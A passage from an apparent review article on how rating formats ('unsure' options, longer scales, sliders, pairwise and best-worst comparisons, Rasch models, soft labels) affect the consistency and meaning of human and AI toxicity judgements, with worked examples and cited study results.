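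Hampton and colleagues also checked whether the comparable scoring had hidden a benefit of offering "maybe". Adding that option moves the thresholds, and students are more consistent about items that are far from a threshold. When students had two options for whether chess is a sport, 58% of answers were no, and students repeated their answer 83% of the time. With three options, 77% of answers were "maybe" or "definitely no", and students stayed on the same side of the threshold between "definitely yes" and "maybe" 87% of the time. At the threshold between "maybe" and "definitely no", the more popular side got only 60% of the answers, and consistency was 77%. After the researchers adjusted for how lopsided the answers to each item were, the two groups still didn't differ in consistency.

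Lopsided answers could have produced some of the improvement for general knowledge too. Students in the first experiment chose "not sure" for 54% of those statements. This left few certain answers, and rare answers alone raise the comparable score. But the improvement in the third experiment remained after an adjustment for this.

The fourth experiment gave 40 students a four-point scale: "100% sure it's true", "probably true", "probably false" and "100% sure it's false". Hampton and colleagues split the answers at each of the three boundaries between options and compared consistency across the splits. If people know when they are certain, their answers should be more consistent when split between "100% sure" and "probably" than when split between "probably true" and "probably false".

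They compared the cuts using the tetrachoric correlation, which uses a table of yes-or-no answers to estimate how closely two underlying bell-curve impressions agree. Unlike exact agreement, it doesn't rise merely because a cut is far from the middle. For general knowledge, the correlation was 0.77 at the middle cut and 0.83 and 0.88 at the outer cuts. For categories and for likes ("I like watching cricket"), the differences between cuts were not significant. A student who was "100% sure" that something belonged to a category was as likely to cross back over that cut as a student who only leaned towards "true".

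People sometimes went from being certain of one answer to being certain of the opposite. This happened in 4% to 7% of all pairs of answers in the three experiments that covered categories, compared with 1% to 3% for general knowledge.

### Why doubt is steadier about facts

Hampton and colleagues explain the difference by what people find when they search their memory. A student who knows nothing about the Uruguayan flag finds nothing and answers "unsure", and the same happens a week later. When asked whether an olive is a fruit, a student always finds some evidence to weigh, but the balance can differ each time. For questions like this, "unsure" covers a range of impressions, and the thresholds at both ends of that range shift between occasions.

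The repetition rates fit this account. In the second experiment, students repeated 54% of their "maybe" answers, well above the 22% we would expect if the two rounds were unrelated, so "maybe" did carry some information about the item. But within two weeks, students changed almost half of their "maybe" answers to a definite "yes" or "no". The belief statements fit less well, because students repeated 77% of their "unsure" answers and the extra option still didn't improve consistency overall.

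According to the same explanation, an "unsure" option should help even with category judgments when the item is unfamiliar. Hampton and colleagues give the example of whether euglena, a single-celled organism, is an animal. They also mention two unpublished studies in which the option improved consistency, one about the meanings of rare words and the other about events in a short video.

Toxicity judgements seem closer to judgements about categories and likes than to answers to general-knowledge questions. The headline comment gives a rater plenty to weigh, such as its sarcasm, its mildness and what might have provoked it, so an "unsure" option probably won't make Ana more consistent about it. The option might work better for a comment that contains a slang term or coded insult she has never seen, because she still won't know the term next week.

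Ana's rating of "I know which street you live on" is harder to predict. If she notices that she can't judge the comment without the rest of the conversation, she could choose "unsure" again next time, because the conversation will still be missing. If she instead imagines a context and rates the comment based on that, she may imagine a different context next time and change her rating.

None of this evidence comes from toxic comments. The participants were students, and most of the statements were a few words long. In the first three experiments, participants were told to give definite answers only when they were completely or almost completely certain. Raters without that instruction may use the option quite differently. In Civil Comments, "Hard to Say" made up only 0.5% of answers, compared with 19% for "maybe" in Hampton's second experiment. An answer that rare could prevent very few contradictions,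 even if raters always repeated it. The French rater recorded doubts in only one of two rounds, so we can't tell whether those doubts would have lasted.

### "Don't know" in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have debated a similar option, "no opinion", for decades. *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook, Berent and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People's answers were no less consistent over time when the survey omitted this option. People were more likely to choose it if they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or had already answered many questions. Tired toxicity raters might likewise choose "unsure" to avoid the effort of deciding.

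Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, defend a "don't know" option for topics that people know little about. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies and gave a random half of them the option. It made little difference to the balance of opinion on most issues. Its effects were mainly among people with little political knowledge and on less prominent issues. People who had the option but gave an opinion anyway were more confident in their answers.

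That agrees with the general-knowledge results, since "don't know" is most useful when people really lack information. But people can be confident and still inconsistent, as the students who were "100% sure" about categories showed. Elkjær and Wlezien asked three questions a second time but switched the formats, so the repeat doesn't show which format produces steadier answers. One respondent who had answered "don't know" and then found the option gone wrote to complain, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer".

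### More points on the scale

Much of the research on longer scales measures test-retest reliability, usually as the correlation between two rounds of answers. In the standard theory, each score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $\sigma_E$ is that of the errors. For the perfectly fine-grained scale in Ana's example, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. MeasuringU's *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?* uses the formula to explain why more points can help. Reliability rises if the added points spread out the true scores by a larger factor than the errors.

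Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate five aspects of the service, such as promptness, at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated all five aspects on eleven scales of different lengths, and 129 repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. Participants also scored each scale from 0 to 100 for how well it let them express their feelings and how quick it was to use.

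| Points on the scale | Test-retest correlation | Lets me express my feelings | Quick to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 18 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 40 | 87 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 64 | 85 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 69 | 84 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 73 | 82 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 73 | 78 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 79 | 71 |

The correlation was lowest for scales with two to four points, highest for those with seven to ten, and dropped slightly for longer ones. It was significantly lower for the 101-point scale than for the eight- and nine-point scales. This may be partly because people had to write down a number on the 101-point scale instead of circling one.

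The number of scale points affected people's ratings of the scales much more than it affected the correlations. People found the two-point scale quick but gave it only 18 out of 100 for expressing their feelings. This supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint that short formats leave raters no way to say what they mean. It doesn't show that the missing options make raters inconsistent, since two-point answers were only a little less reliable than the rest.

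Two features of the study may have kept the differences between scales small. Everyone used all eleven scales in one sitting, so an answer on one could influence the next. The overall ratings were also widely spread, with about a third of people at 25 or below and a third above 80, and large true differences in what is being rated make any scale look reliable. In Ana's example, the correlation on a perfectly fine-grained scale would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 if the comments had a standard deviation of σ instead of 2σ. A dataset of mostly borderline comments would lower the correlation in this way.

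Other researchers broadly agree that very short scales are worse. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommend four to seven points and found little to gain beyond seven. But Preston and Colman cite Bendig, who found similar test-retest reliability for scales with two to nine points, and Matell and Jacoby, who concluded that two or three points might be enough.

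Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 questions from five American surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions tended to be more reliable when they had more options, with some important exceptions, and when they labeled more of the scale points with words. Questions that offered "don't know" were no more reliable than the others. The questions also covered different topics, so it is hard to attribute any difference in reliability to format.

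Alwin and Krosnick also suggest why adding scale points may not make raters more consistent. On one theory of attitudes, a person accepts a range of points on the scale. Someone who has to pick one point from that range may pick it partly at random, and a finer scale puts more points inside the range.

None of these correlations is a self-disagreement rate, so a correlation of 0.94 on a nine-point scale doesn't mean that people gave the same answer 94% of the time. Correlation is also unaffected by shifts that all raters share. If they all scored every comment one point higher in the second round, the correlation could still be perfect.

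### Sliders

A slider goes further by removing the list of options altogether. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) thought raters might be inconsistent because they repeatedly had to choose between two options that didn't fit. Zhang and colleagues had much the same suspicion about short scales.

In one experiment, crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged how fluent machine translations were. Some used five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and others used a slider with labels only at its ends. Each batch of 100 sentences contained ten exact repeats, with at least 40 other judgements between each repeat and its original.

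Workers with the five options repeated their answer 60.4% of the time (kappa 0.505). To make the slider comparable, Graham and colleagues divided it into five equal parts, and workers' repeat answers fell in the same part 59.7% of the time (kappa 0.496). So the slider made no real difference to consistency, as we would expect if most of the noise comes from people's impressions rather than the options.

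When the same worker judged the same sentence twice, the unprocessed slider scores differed by an average of 14 points out of 100. Scores from two different workers differed by an average of 29 points. A rater would therefore be unlikely to reproduce the difference between a 60 and a 63, although averaging over many ratings can still make use of it.

Self-agreement on the slider rose to 71.8% after Graham and colleagues removed unreliable workers. To identify these workers, they also included in each batch copies of translations that they had damaged by repeating two words. They kept only workers who lowered their scores for damaged copies significantly more than they changed their scores for exact repeats. Only 13% of the workers passed, and they had supplied 23.5% of the judgements.

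Part of that improvement comes from the filter itself, because workers who rate exact repeats erratically are less likely to pass it. But the same filter raised self-agreement on the five-point scale only from 60.4% to 61.4%. A slider appears to expose unreliable raters better, since five options are too coarse to show a small drop in fluency. In a follow-up, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report that their method is much better at detecting significant differences between translation systems.

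A slider also lets researchers adjust for raters who are generally harsh or lenient, by measuring each score against that rater's own average and spread. This makes scores from different raters easier to compare, but it can't stop one rater from giving the same comment different scores.

In toxicity labelling, the closest equivalent to the damaged translations would be pairs of comments that differ by one added insult. A rater's scores are not very informative if they vary as much between exact repeats as they do within these pairs. As with the translations, a strict cutoff would exclude many people who were trying their best, and Graham and colleagues withheld payment only from workers whose answers were clearly automated or extremely careless.

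### Model judges on four scales

Researchers increasingly use AI models as raters, and can easily have them repeat a task with a different scale. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff published *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, which compares four scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. They had ten models score 521 sentences for toxicity. For comparison, 15 people rated each sentence on the seven-point scale with "Slightly toxic" as its second point. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the model scores to the same 1–7 range.

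| Scale the models used | Average gap from the human average, per sentence | Average size of a model's overall bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The finer scales did slightly better, but much of their advantage may be due to rounding. The average of 15 human ratings is often a number like 2.4, which a model limited to whole numbers can't match. If rounding errors are independent of the models' other errors, rounding alone would increase a gap of 0.54 to about 0.59, which would account for most of the difference between the 0–100 and 1–7 scales.

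The scale from −3 to 3 did clearly worse than the one from 1 to 7, although both have seven points. Models using it tended to overrate toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as "neutral". On this scale a harmless sentence should get −3, and a 0 converts to a 4, which is labeled "Moderately toxic" on the human raters' scale. Changing only the scale shifted a model's average score by up to 0.93 points.

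More detailed instructions, with a description of each point and more examples, reduced the average gap from 0.68 to 0.50. This reduction was larger than the one from moving the models from a 1–7 scale to a 0–100 scale, and it fits the survey finding that points labeled with words are more reliable. However, the examples included scores based on human ratings, so they also showed the models how these particular people used the scale.

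A smaller gap from the human average indicates greater accuracy, not greater consistency. In the study, models didn't score the same sentence twice under the same conditions, and human raters saw each sentence once and used only the seven-point scale. To test whether a finer scale makes human raters more consistent, researchers would need to randomly assign people to scales with two, three, five, seven or 101 points, have them rate the same comments again two weeks later, and report both exact agreement and the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

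## Can comparisons or several questions place comments on a continuous scale?

A scale with more options still depends on where each rater puts the boundaries between them. Researchers can avoid this by asking which of two comments is more toxic, which requires no boundaries. Or they can ask several questions about each comment and use the answers to estimate both the rater's strictness and the comment's position on a continuous scale.

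### Which of these two is more toxic?

Suppose Ana perceives the headline comment at 0.30 on average, and another imaginary comment, "People like you shouldn't be allowed to post here," at 0.45. On any one reading, her impressions are $s_1 + e_1$ and $s_2 + e_2$, where $e$ is noise as before. She picks the second comment as more toxic when

$$s_2 + e_2 > s_1 + e_1$$

Her threshold has dropped out, and so has any wandering of the threshold. The noise in her impressions is still there. If the noise is independent for the two comments and has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ for each, the chance that she picks the second is

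$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_e}\right)$$

This is a simple version of a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. With $\sigma_e$ at 0.15, Ana picks the second comment 76% of the time. If she compared the same two comments twice, she would contradict herself 36% of the time.

The gain is clearest for Ben. He would answer "not toxic" to both comments almost every time, so we learn almost nothing from his yes-or-no answers about which is worse. If he perceives the comments as Ana does, his choices between them are as informative as hers.

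A comparison isn't always steadier than a yes-or-no answer, though, because it replaces the noise in the threshold with the noise in a second impression. If Ana's threshold is steadier than her impressions, her choices between comments will be noisier than her yes-or-no answers. But a bad mood that makes both comments seem worse by the same amount doesn't affect which one she picks. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues make a similar argument about desensitisation in *Ruddit* (2021), that a rater who no longer finds either comment very offensive can still tell which is more so. Ana could still reverse her choice if on Monday she thinks about rudeness and on Friday she thinks about people leaving the discussion.

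Raters also contradict themselves on comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. That is the rate we would expect if raters had an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer in each pair and chose independently each time. Because raters could also answer "about the same", some of the mismatches may have been changes from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. Raters were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers dropped those pairs from their tests and kept the "much better" ones.

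Jigsaw had the same difficulty with toxicity. For a public competition on the severity of toxic comments, it had expert raters choose the more harmful comment in each pair, using their own notion of toxicity. According to *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic, and agree much more when one is obviously worse.

A tie option would spare raters these random choices, but it would bring thresholds back, because each rater would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where raters judged aesthetic quality, one rater never declared a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time. Even so, each rater's ranking was closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored one item at a time (0.71 to 0.87).

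### How choices become distances

To turn choices into positions on a scale, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each comment a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A is chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

If raters choose the second comment over the headline comment 76% of the time, the difference in strength is $\log(0.76/0.24)$, or about 1.15. If they also choose a third comment over the second 76% of the time, the third should be 2.3 above the headline comment, and raters should choose it over the headline comment 91% of the time. Thurstone's formula gives 92%, so the choice between the two curves hardly matters.

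The model can estimate how far apart comments are only if raters' choices are somewhat inconsistent. If everybody always chose the second comment over the headline comment, we would know the order but not the distance, since any large difference in strength would fit equally well. We learn how close two comments are when raters waver or disagree over them.

Comparing every comment with every other is impractical because a dataset of 6,000 comments contains about 18 million pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which has AI models compare texts for bias, identifies the growth in the number of pairs as the method's main problem and simulates ways to use fewer comparisons.

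### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer. A rater sees a small group of comments, usually four, and picks the most and the least toxic. If the rater picks A as the most toxic and D as the least, A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C is unknown, so two picks order five of the six pairs.

Hada and colleagues used this method to build Ruddit, a dataset of 6,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit. Their subject was offensiveness, which they defined broadly enough to include hurtful sarcasm, name-calling and displays of anger. They made 12,000 random groups of four, with each comment in eight groups, and planned for six raters per group. Each comment therefore received about 48 judgements. Its score is

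$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most offensive} - \text{times chosen as least offensive}}{\text{times judged}}$$

If raters chose a comment as most offensive 18 times out of 48 and as least offensive 6 times, it would score (18 − 6)/48, or 0.25. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

This gives mild rudeness its own range of scores. One Ruddit comment, which ends "So, care to answer that question again?", scored 0.083. It is about as snide as the headline comment, and a majority vote would probably have recorded it as harmless. Hada and colleagues describe comments in the middle fifth of the scale, from −0.2 to 0.2, as mostly neutral, with those towards the upper end potentially offensive.

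Scores near the middle can also hide disagreement. A comment scores 0 if nobody picks it, but also if raters pick it as most offensive 24 times and least offensive 24 times. "I know which street you live on" could easily end up in the middle because some raters take it as a threat and others as friendly talk. Hada and colleagues released the individual answers as well as the scores, so other researchers can tell these cases apart.

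### Steady scores from unsteady raters

To check whether the scores were reproducible, Hada and colleagues randomly split the answers for each group of comments in half. They scored every comment separately from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 100 times, and the average correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.88.

The two halves behind this figure contain answers from different people, or from one person about different groups of comments. The test doesn't measure whether a rater who sees the same four comments again makes the same picks, so the figure doesn't show that comparisons make raters consistent.

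Averaging can produce a high correlation from very noisy judgements. If single judgements of the same comment correlate at $r$ and their errors are independent, averages of $k$ judgements correlate at

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Each half of the Ruddit data has about 24 judgements per comment. With $k = 24$, an $r$ of only about 0.23 is enough to give an $R$ of 0.88.

Even 0.88 may be slightly too high. Both halves use the same groups of four, so a comment grouped by chance with unusually vicious ones would get a low score in both. With new random groups, it would be compared with different comments, and the correlation between the old and new scores would be somewhat lower.

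An earlier project shows the same gap between individual answers and averages. In *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people pick the most positive and the most negative of four words or phrases. Between 80% and 82% of the answers matched the most popular answer, yet the split-half reliability was at least 0.98.

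They also measured how far apart two terms had to be before people reliably noticed. When the terms' scores differed by 0.4 or more on a scale from −1 to 1, over 90% of the relevant answers put them in the expected order. The smallest detectable difference was between 0.07 and 0.09, meaning the researchers could be 99.9% confident that more than half of the answers went the right way. This threshold would shrink with more data, so it describes a crowd and not what any one person can perceive.

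### A direct test against rating scales

The best-known comparison of the two methods is *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), which measured how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the rating scale, 20 people rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, 10 people judged each of 6,414 groups of four terms. Each method used about 64,000 answers.

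| Terms | Split-half reliability, best-worst scaling | Split-half reliability, rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the answers that the rating scale needed. Its advantage was largest for the phrases in the last row, which are the closest equivalent to borderline comments because their meaning is mild and takes some working out. The low correlations there are partly expected because all 83 phrases have similar scores. But both methods were tested on the same phrases, and the rating scale barely produced a repeatable order.

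The comparison favours best-worst scaling by counting a judgement about four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of a single term. Annotators therefore saw each term 80 times under best-worst scaling and 20 times under the rating scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that they did not measure the mental effort of the two tasks. The extra reading takes little time when the items are single words, but four paragraphs of argument take about four times as long to read as one.

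The study also measured how often people contradicted their own ratings, but only on the rating scale. Raters saw 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, and changed their rating 37% of the time. The changes averaged 1.27 points. Since the smallest possible change is one point, at least 73% of the changes must have been exactly one point, as we would expect from noise around closely spaced thresholds. But 12 of the 90 repeated phrases had an average difference of two points or more.

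Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude from the repeats that it is hard to stay consistent on a rating scale. They may be right, but they report no repeats for best-worst scaling, so we don't know whether it did any better on this measure.

Studies of other subjects come closer to an answer. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, people judged the attractiveness of faces in two sessions. The correlation between each person's scores in the two sessions averaged 0.76 with best-worst scaling and 0.63 with Likert ratings. Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) also favour best-worst scaling in *Beyond Likert ratings*, after a similar comparison in which 73 children aged five and six judged how trustworthy faces looked. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) found that people's preferences were steadier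 with best-worst scaling than when they ranked all the options, even over a few minutes.

These results do concern whether people agree with themselves, but each person's best-worst score for a face combines their picks from several groups, so some of the improvement probably comes from averaging. To test whether picks are steadier than ratings for toxic comments, researchers would have to show the same groups of four to the same people weeks apart, and give those who rate comments instead the same amount of reading time.

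### No zero point

The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between comments' strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of the predictions. Comparisons therefore can't show whether any comment is toxic, only whether it is more toxic than the others.

The zero point of best-worst scores results from how they are calculated, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that a comment is neutral. Every answer adds one "most offensive" pick and one "least offensive" pick, so if all comments appear equally often, their scores must average exactly 0, whether the dataset consists of thank-you notes or death threats. The headline comment would score close to 1 among the thank-you notes and close to −1 among the threats. Ruddit's labels for the ends of the scale, "maximally supportive" and "maximally offensive", fit because Hada and colleagues sampled a broad mixture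 of Reddit comments.

A moderator needs a scale with a zero point to decide which comments to remove, but not to decide which to review first.

Best-worst scores don't determine which cutoff to use for calling a tweet hateful, and *Annotating Hate Speech* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice changes the share of tweets labelled hateful. Crowdworkers labelled 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways: yes or no, a five-point scale, and best-worst scaling with each tweet in four groups. The majority vote on the yes-or-no question labelled about 16% of tweets hateful. With best-worst scores, the share was over 40% with a cutoff of 0, somewhere between 13% and 17% with a cutoff of 0.5 (the paper's text and its results table differ), and 4% with a cutoff of 0.75.

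Best-worst scaling also took the most time and money of the three methods. The five-point scale cost about the same as the yes-or-no question but took twice as long.

The experiment by Poletto and colleagues gives little reason to prefer best-worst scaling to yes-or-no labels. They argue that it is worth the extra work because a classifier trained on best-worst scores cut at 0 had a macro F1 of 0.644, compared with 0.627 for one trained on yes-or-no labels. Macro F1 averages how well a classifier handles hateful and harmless tweets. But each classifier was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and cutting at 0 makes the hateful class nearly three times as large, which makes it easier to learn. With a cutoff of 0.5, where the share of hateful tweets is close to that of the yes-or-no labels, best-worst scaling scored only 0.601.

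Researchers could use a few yes-or-no judgements to set the scale's missing zero. They could choose comments spread along the scale, ask many raters whether each is toxic, and place zero at the score where half say yes. Raters' thresholds would affect the results again, but only at this step, and another website could set its own cutoff without new comparisons.

### Comparisons made by people and by models

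Researchers still use these methods with human raters. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 best-worst judgements on groups of four sentences to measure how intensely each sentence praised somebody, and used the scores to check AI models' ratings.

Increasingly, though, AI models make the comparisons themselves. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) describes a study by Akben and Satko (2025) in which a model compared texts in a tournament. The researchers converted the results to harmfulness scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. This method detected hate speech and microaggressions more accurately than asking the model for a label. However, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) observes that many studies of comparisons don't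 test them adequately against direct scoring.

### Ten questions about one comment

The second approach keeps each rater's thresholds and estimates them. Its main example is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) present in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They paid 11,143 Americans to answer ten questions about comments drawn from a set of 50,070 from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A Rasch model combines the answers, using the same equation we used earlier to show how two raters can use "slightly toxic" differently. The logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses an option over the one just below it is $\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$, where $\theta$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity and $\tau$ is the difficulty of the step between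 the two options. A rater with a high severity is less likely to call a comment hateful.

The questions cover different parts of the scale. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the wording of each question and lists the answer options that the researchers later merged because the model fitted better with fewer.

| Question: what the rater judges | Difficulty | Options offered | Options after merging |
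|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from strongly positive to strongly negative | −2.62 | 5 | 5 |
| Respect or disrespect for the group | −2.26 | 5 | 5 |
| Whether the comment attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 5 | 4 |
| Whether it is insulting | −0.94 | 5 | 4 |
| Whether it calls the group inferior or superior | −0.51 | 5 | 2 |
| Whether it dehumanises the group | 0.61 | 5 | 2 |
| Whether it is humiliating | 0.63 | 5 | 3 |
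| Whether it is hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
| Whether it calls for violence | 2.22 | 5 | 2 |
| Whether it calls for the killing of a large part of the group | 3.11 | 5 | 2 |

As a rough example, we can treat the questions about dehumanising language, violence and killing as yes-or-no questions with $\tau$ at 0. For a comment with a hatefulness of 1, a rater of average severity would answer yes 60%, 23% and 11% of the time, respectively. A rater whose severity is 1 point higher would answer yes 35%, 10% and 4% of the time. In the model, this difference comes from the raters' severity, and the comment has the same $\theta$ in both cases.

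Raters must have some comments in common. Otherwise, when a rater gives only low ratings, we can't tell whether the rater is slow to see hatefulness or the comments were mild. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 20 ordinary comments and six from a small reference set that covered the whole range of hatefulness. Four people labelled each ordinary comment, while the reference comments received between 500 and 1,200 ratings each. These overlaps connected all the raters in a single network.

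The merged options show where fine distinctions helped. Raters could distinguish five grades of respect and sentiment, the questions that matter most for mild comments. For calls to violence, the distinction between "agree" and "strongly agree" added mostly noise. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to vague wording and suggest more concrete options. The "unclear" option on the hate speech question was also merged.

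Unlike comparisons, this method can show whether a comment meets a threshold, such as the one for hate speech, because each question has a meaning of its own. In the simplified yes-or-no version, a rater of average severity is equally likely to answer yes or no to the hate speech question when a comment's $\theta$ is 0.86.

### How precise and consistent are the scores?

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comment scores. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, the current version of their paper, they interpret this to mean that the scale can distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.06, so this reliability implies a typical error of about 0.5 per comment. Two ordinary comments with scores of 0.9 and 1.2 are therefore too close to rank confidently.

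Kennedy and colleagues tested the scale's finer distinctions with the reference comments, which they had sorted in advance into eight levels, from counterspeech and support to genocidal speech. Average scores rose with each level of hatefulness, but hostile comments scored close to dehumanising ones, and violent comments close to genocidal ones. The researchers considered merging the levels in each pair.

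The reliability estimate of 0.94 may also be too high. The model assumes that a rater's ten answers about a comment are independent once we know the comment's hatefulness and the rater's severity. But if Ana misses the sarcasm in a comment, all ten answers will be wrong in the same direction, and the model will count one mistake as ten pieces of evidence. Kennedy and colleagues say that a "rater bundle model", which allows for such links, would estimate reliability more accurately.

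Rasch measurement requires each rater to interpret the questions consistently, because otherwise a single number can't describe that rater's severity. Kennedy and colleagues state this requirement, but the analysis contains no test in which raters labelled the same comment twice. The method doesn't require raters to agree with one another, and on these questions they mostly didn't. Sachdeva and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic that corrects for chance, was below 0.5 for all ten questions.

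As a substitute, the researchers checked how well each rater's answers fitted the model. The fit statistic should be about 1. A much higher value means the answers are more random than expected, and a much lower one means they are more regular, perhaps because the rater kept choosing the same option. The researchers excluded raters below 0.37 or above 1.9, along with people who had worked too fast or failed other checks, which left 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. A poor fit may come from wavering, but a rater with firm and unusual opinions could also fit badly. Someone who is always harsh about jokes at the expense of one religion and relaxed about everything else might appear to answer randomly, because the model assigns each rater a single level of severity.

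Such patterns also appear when AI models act as raters. *Rating the Raters* had nine models answer the same ten questions. When it allowed each model's severity to vary with the group that a comment targeted, 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted. Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to give hateful answers, although the effect was significant only for the four least capable. In the largest case, the odds of choosing an answer one step more hateful fell by almost half. Each model rated each comment only once per condition, so the study doesn't show how often a model would contradict itself under identical conditions.

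The same study found that the models often agreed on questions whose answer options were not working properly. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the estimated thresholds between the five options were out of order. High agreement therefore doesn't show that raters are treating the options as successive levels of a scale.

Researchers don't have to assume that one number describes a rater. *VetScore* (2026), which measures how harmful errors in answers to veterinary questions could be, gives every rater a separate set of thresholds. That would suit Ben if he uses "slightly toxic" readily and "extremely toxic" almost never. However, each rater must label enough items for researchers to estimate every threshold.

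### Different kinds of toxicity on one line

Both approaches assume that comments differ along a single dimension, but the evidence for this is mixed for hate speech. Correlations between answers to the ten questions are all positive, but they range from 0.31 to 0.93. Insult and disrespect are strongly correlated, as are violence and genocide, while some other pairs are only weakly correlated.

The hate speech scale wasn't built to measure toxicity, which is a broader idea. One of its reference comments tells somebody to get a job at a sporting goods shop and "try to work at being a better person". The comment scores −0.50, and the researchers classify it as neutral because it doesn't attack a group, though many people would find it rude. Raters skipped eight of the ten questions when a comment mentioned no identity group, so they would answer only two about the headline comment.

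Sachdeva and colleagues suggest building a similar scale for toxicity. Raters could answer separate questions about whether a comment is rude, whether it would make them leave, and whether it is threatening. That would stop Ana from silently switching between the first two. But a vague threat can be polite, and friendly banter can be full of swearing, so the answers might not fit on a single scale.

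Comparisons run into the same problem in a different form. Suppose three comments are obscene, insulting and threatening, and raters fall into three equal camps:

| Camp | Most toxic | Middle | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obscene | Insulting | Threatening |
| 2 | Insulting | Threatening | Obscene |
| 3 | Threatening | Obscene | Insulting |

If two thirds of raters choose an obscene comment over an insulting one, two thirds choose the insulting one over a threatening one, and two thirds choose the threatening one over the obscene one, no arrangement of the comments on a line can reproduce these majorities. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three comments the same strength and predict an even split for every pair, even if every rater had a firm opinion. Asking raters to compare obscenity, insult and threat separately would avoid this cycle but require three times as many comparisons.

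## Can a rater report a graded or uncertain judgment directly?

With comparisons and Rasch models, researchers infer a comment's place on a scale from many simple answers. They could instead ask Ana how toxic she finds a comment and how unsure she is. She could reply with a percentage, with a soft label that divides 100% among several options, with a range on a scale, or with a response set, which lists every option she considers reasonable.

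Take the headline comment, which she finds slightly rude, and "I know which street you live on," which she thinks is probably friendly but might be a threat. Her answers could look like this:

| Format | Headline comment | Street comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she would call it toxic | 40% | 25% |
| Soft label on the five-point scale | 20% "not toxic", 70% "slightly toxic", 10% "moderately toxic" | 75% "not toxic", 25% "extremely toxic" |
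| Range on a scale from 0 to 100 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 95 |
| Response set from "Very Toxic", "Toxic" and "Not Toxic" | "Toxic" and "Not Toxic" | "Very Toxic" and "Not Toxic" |

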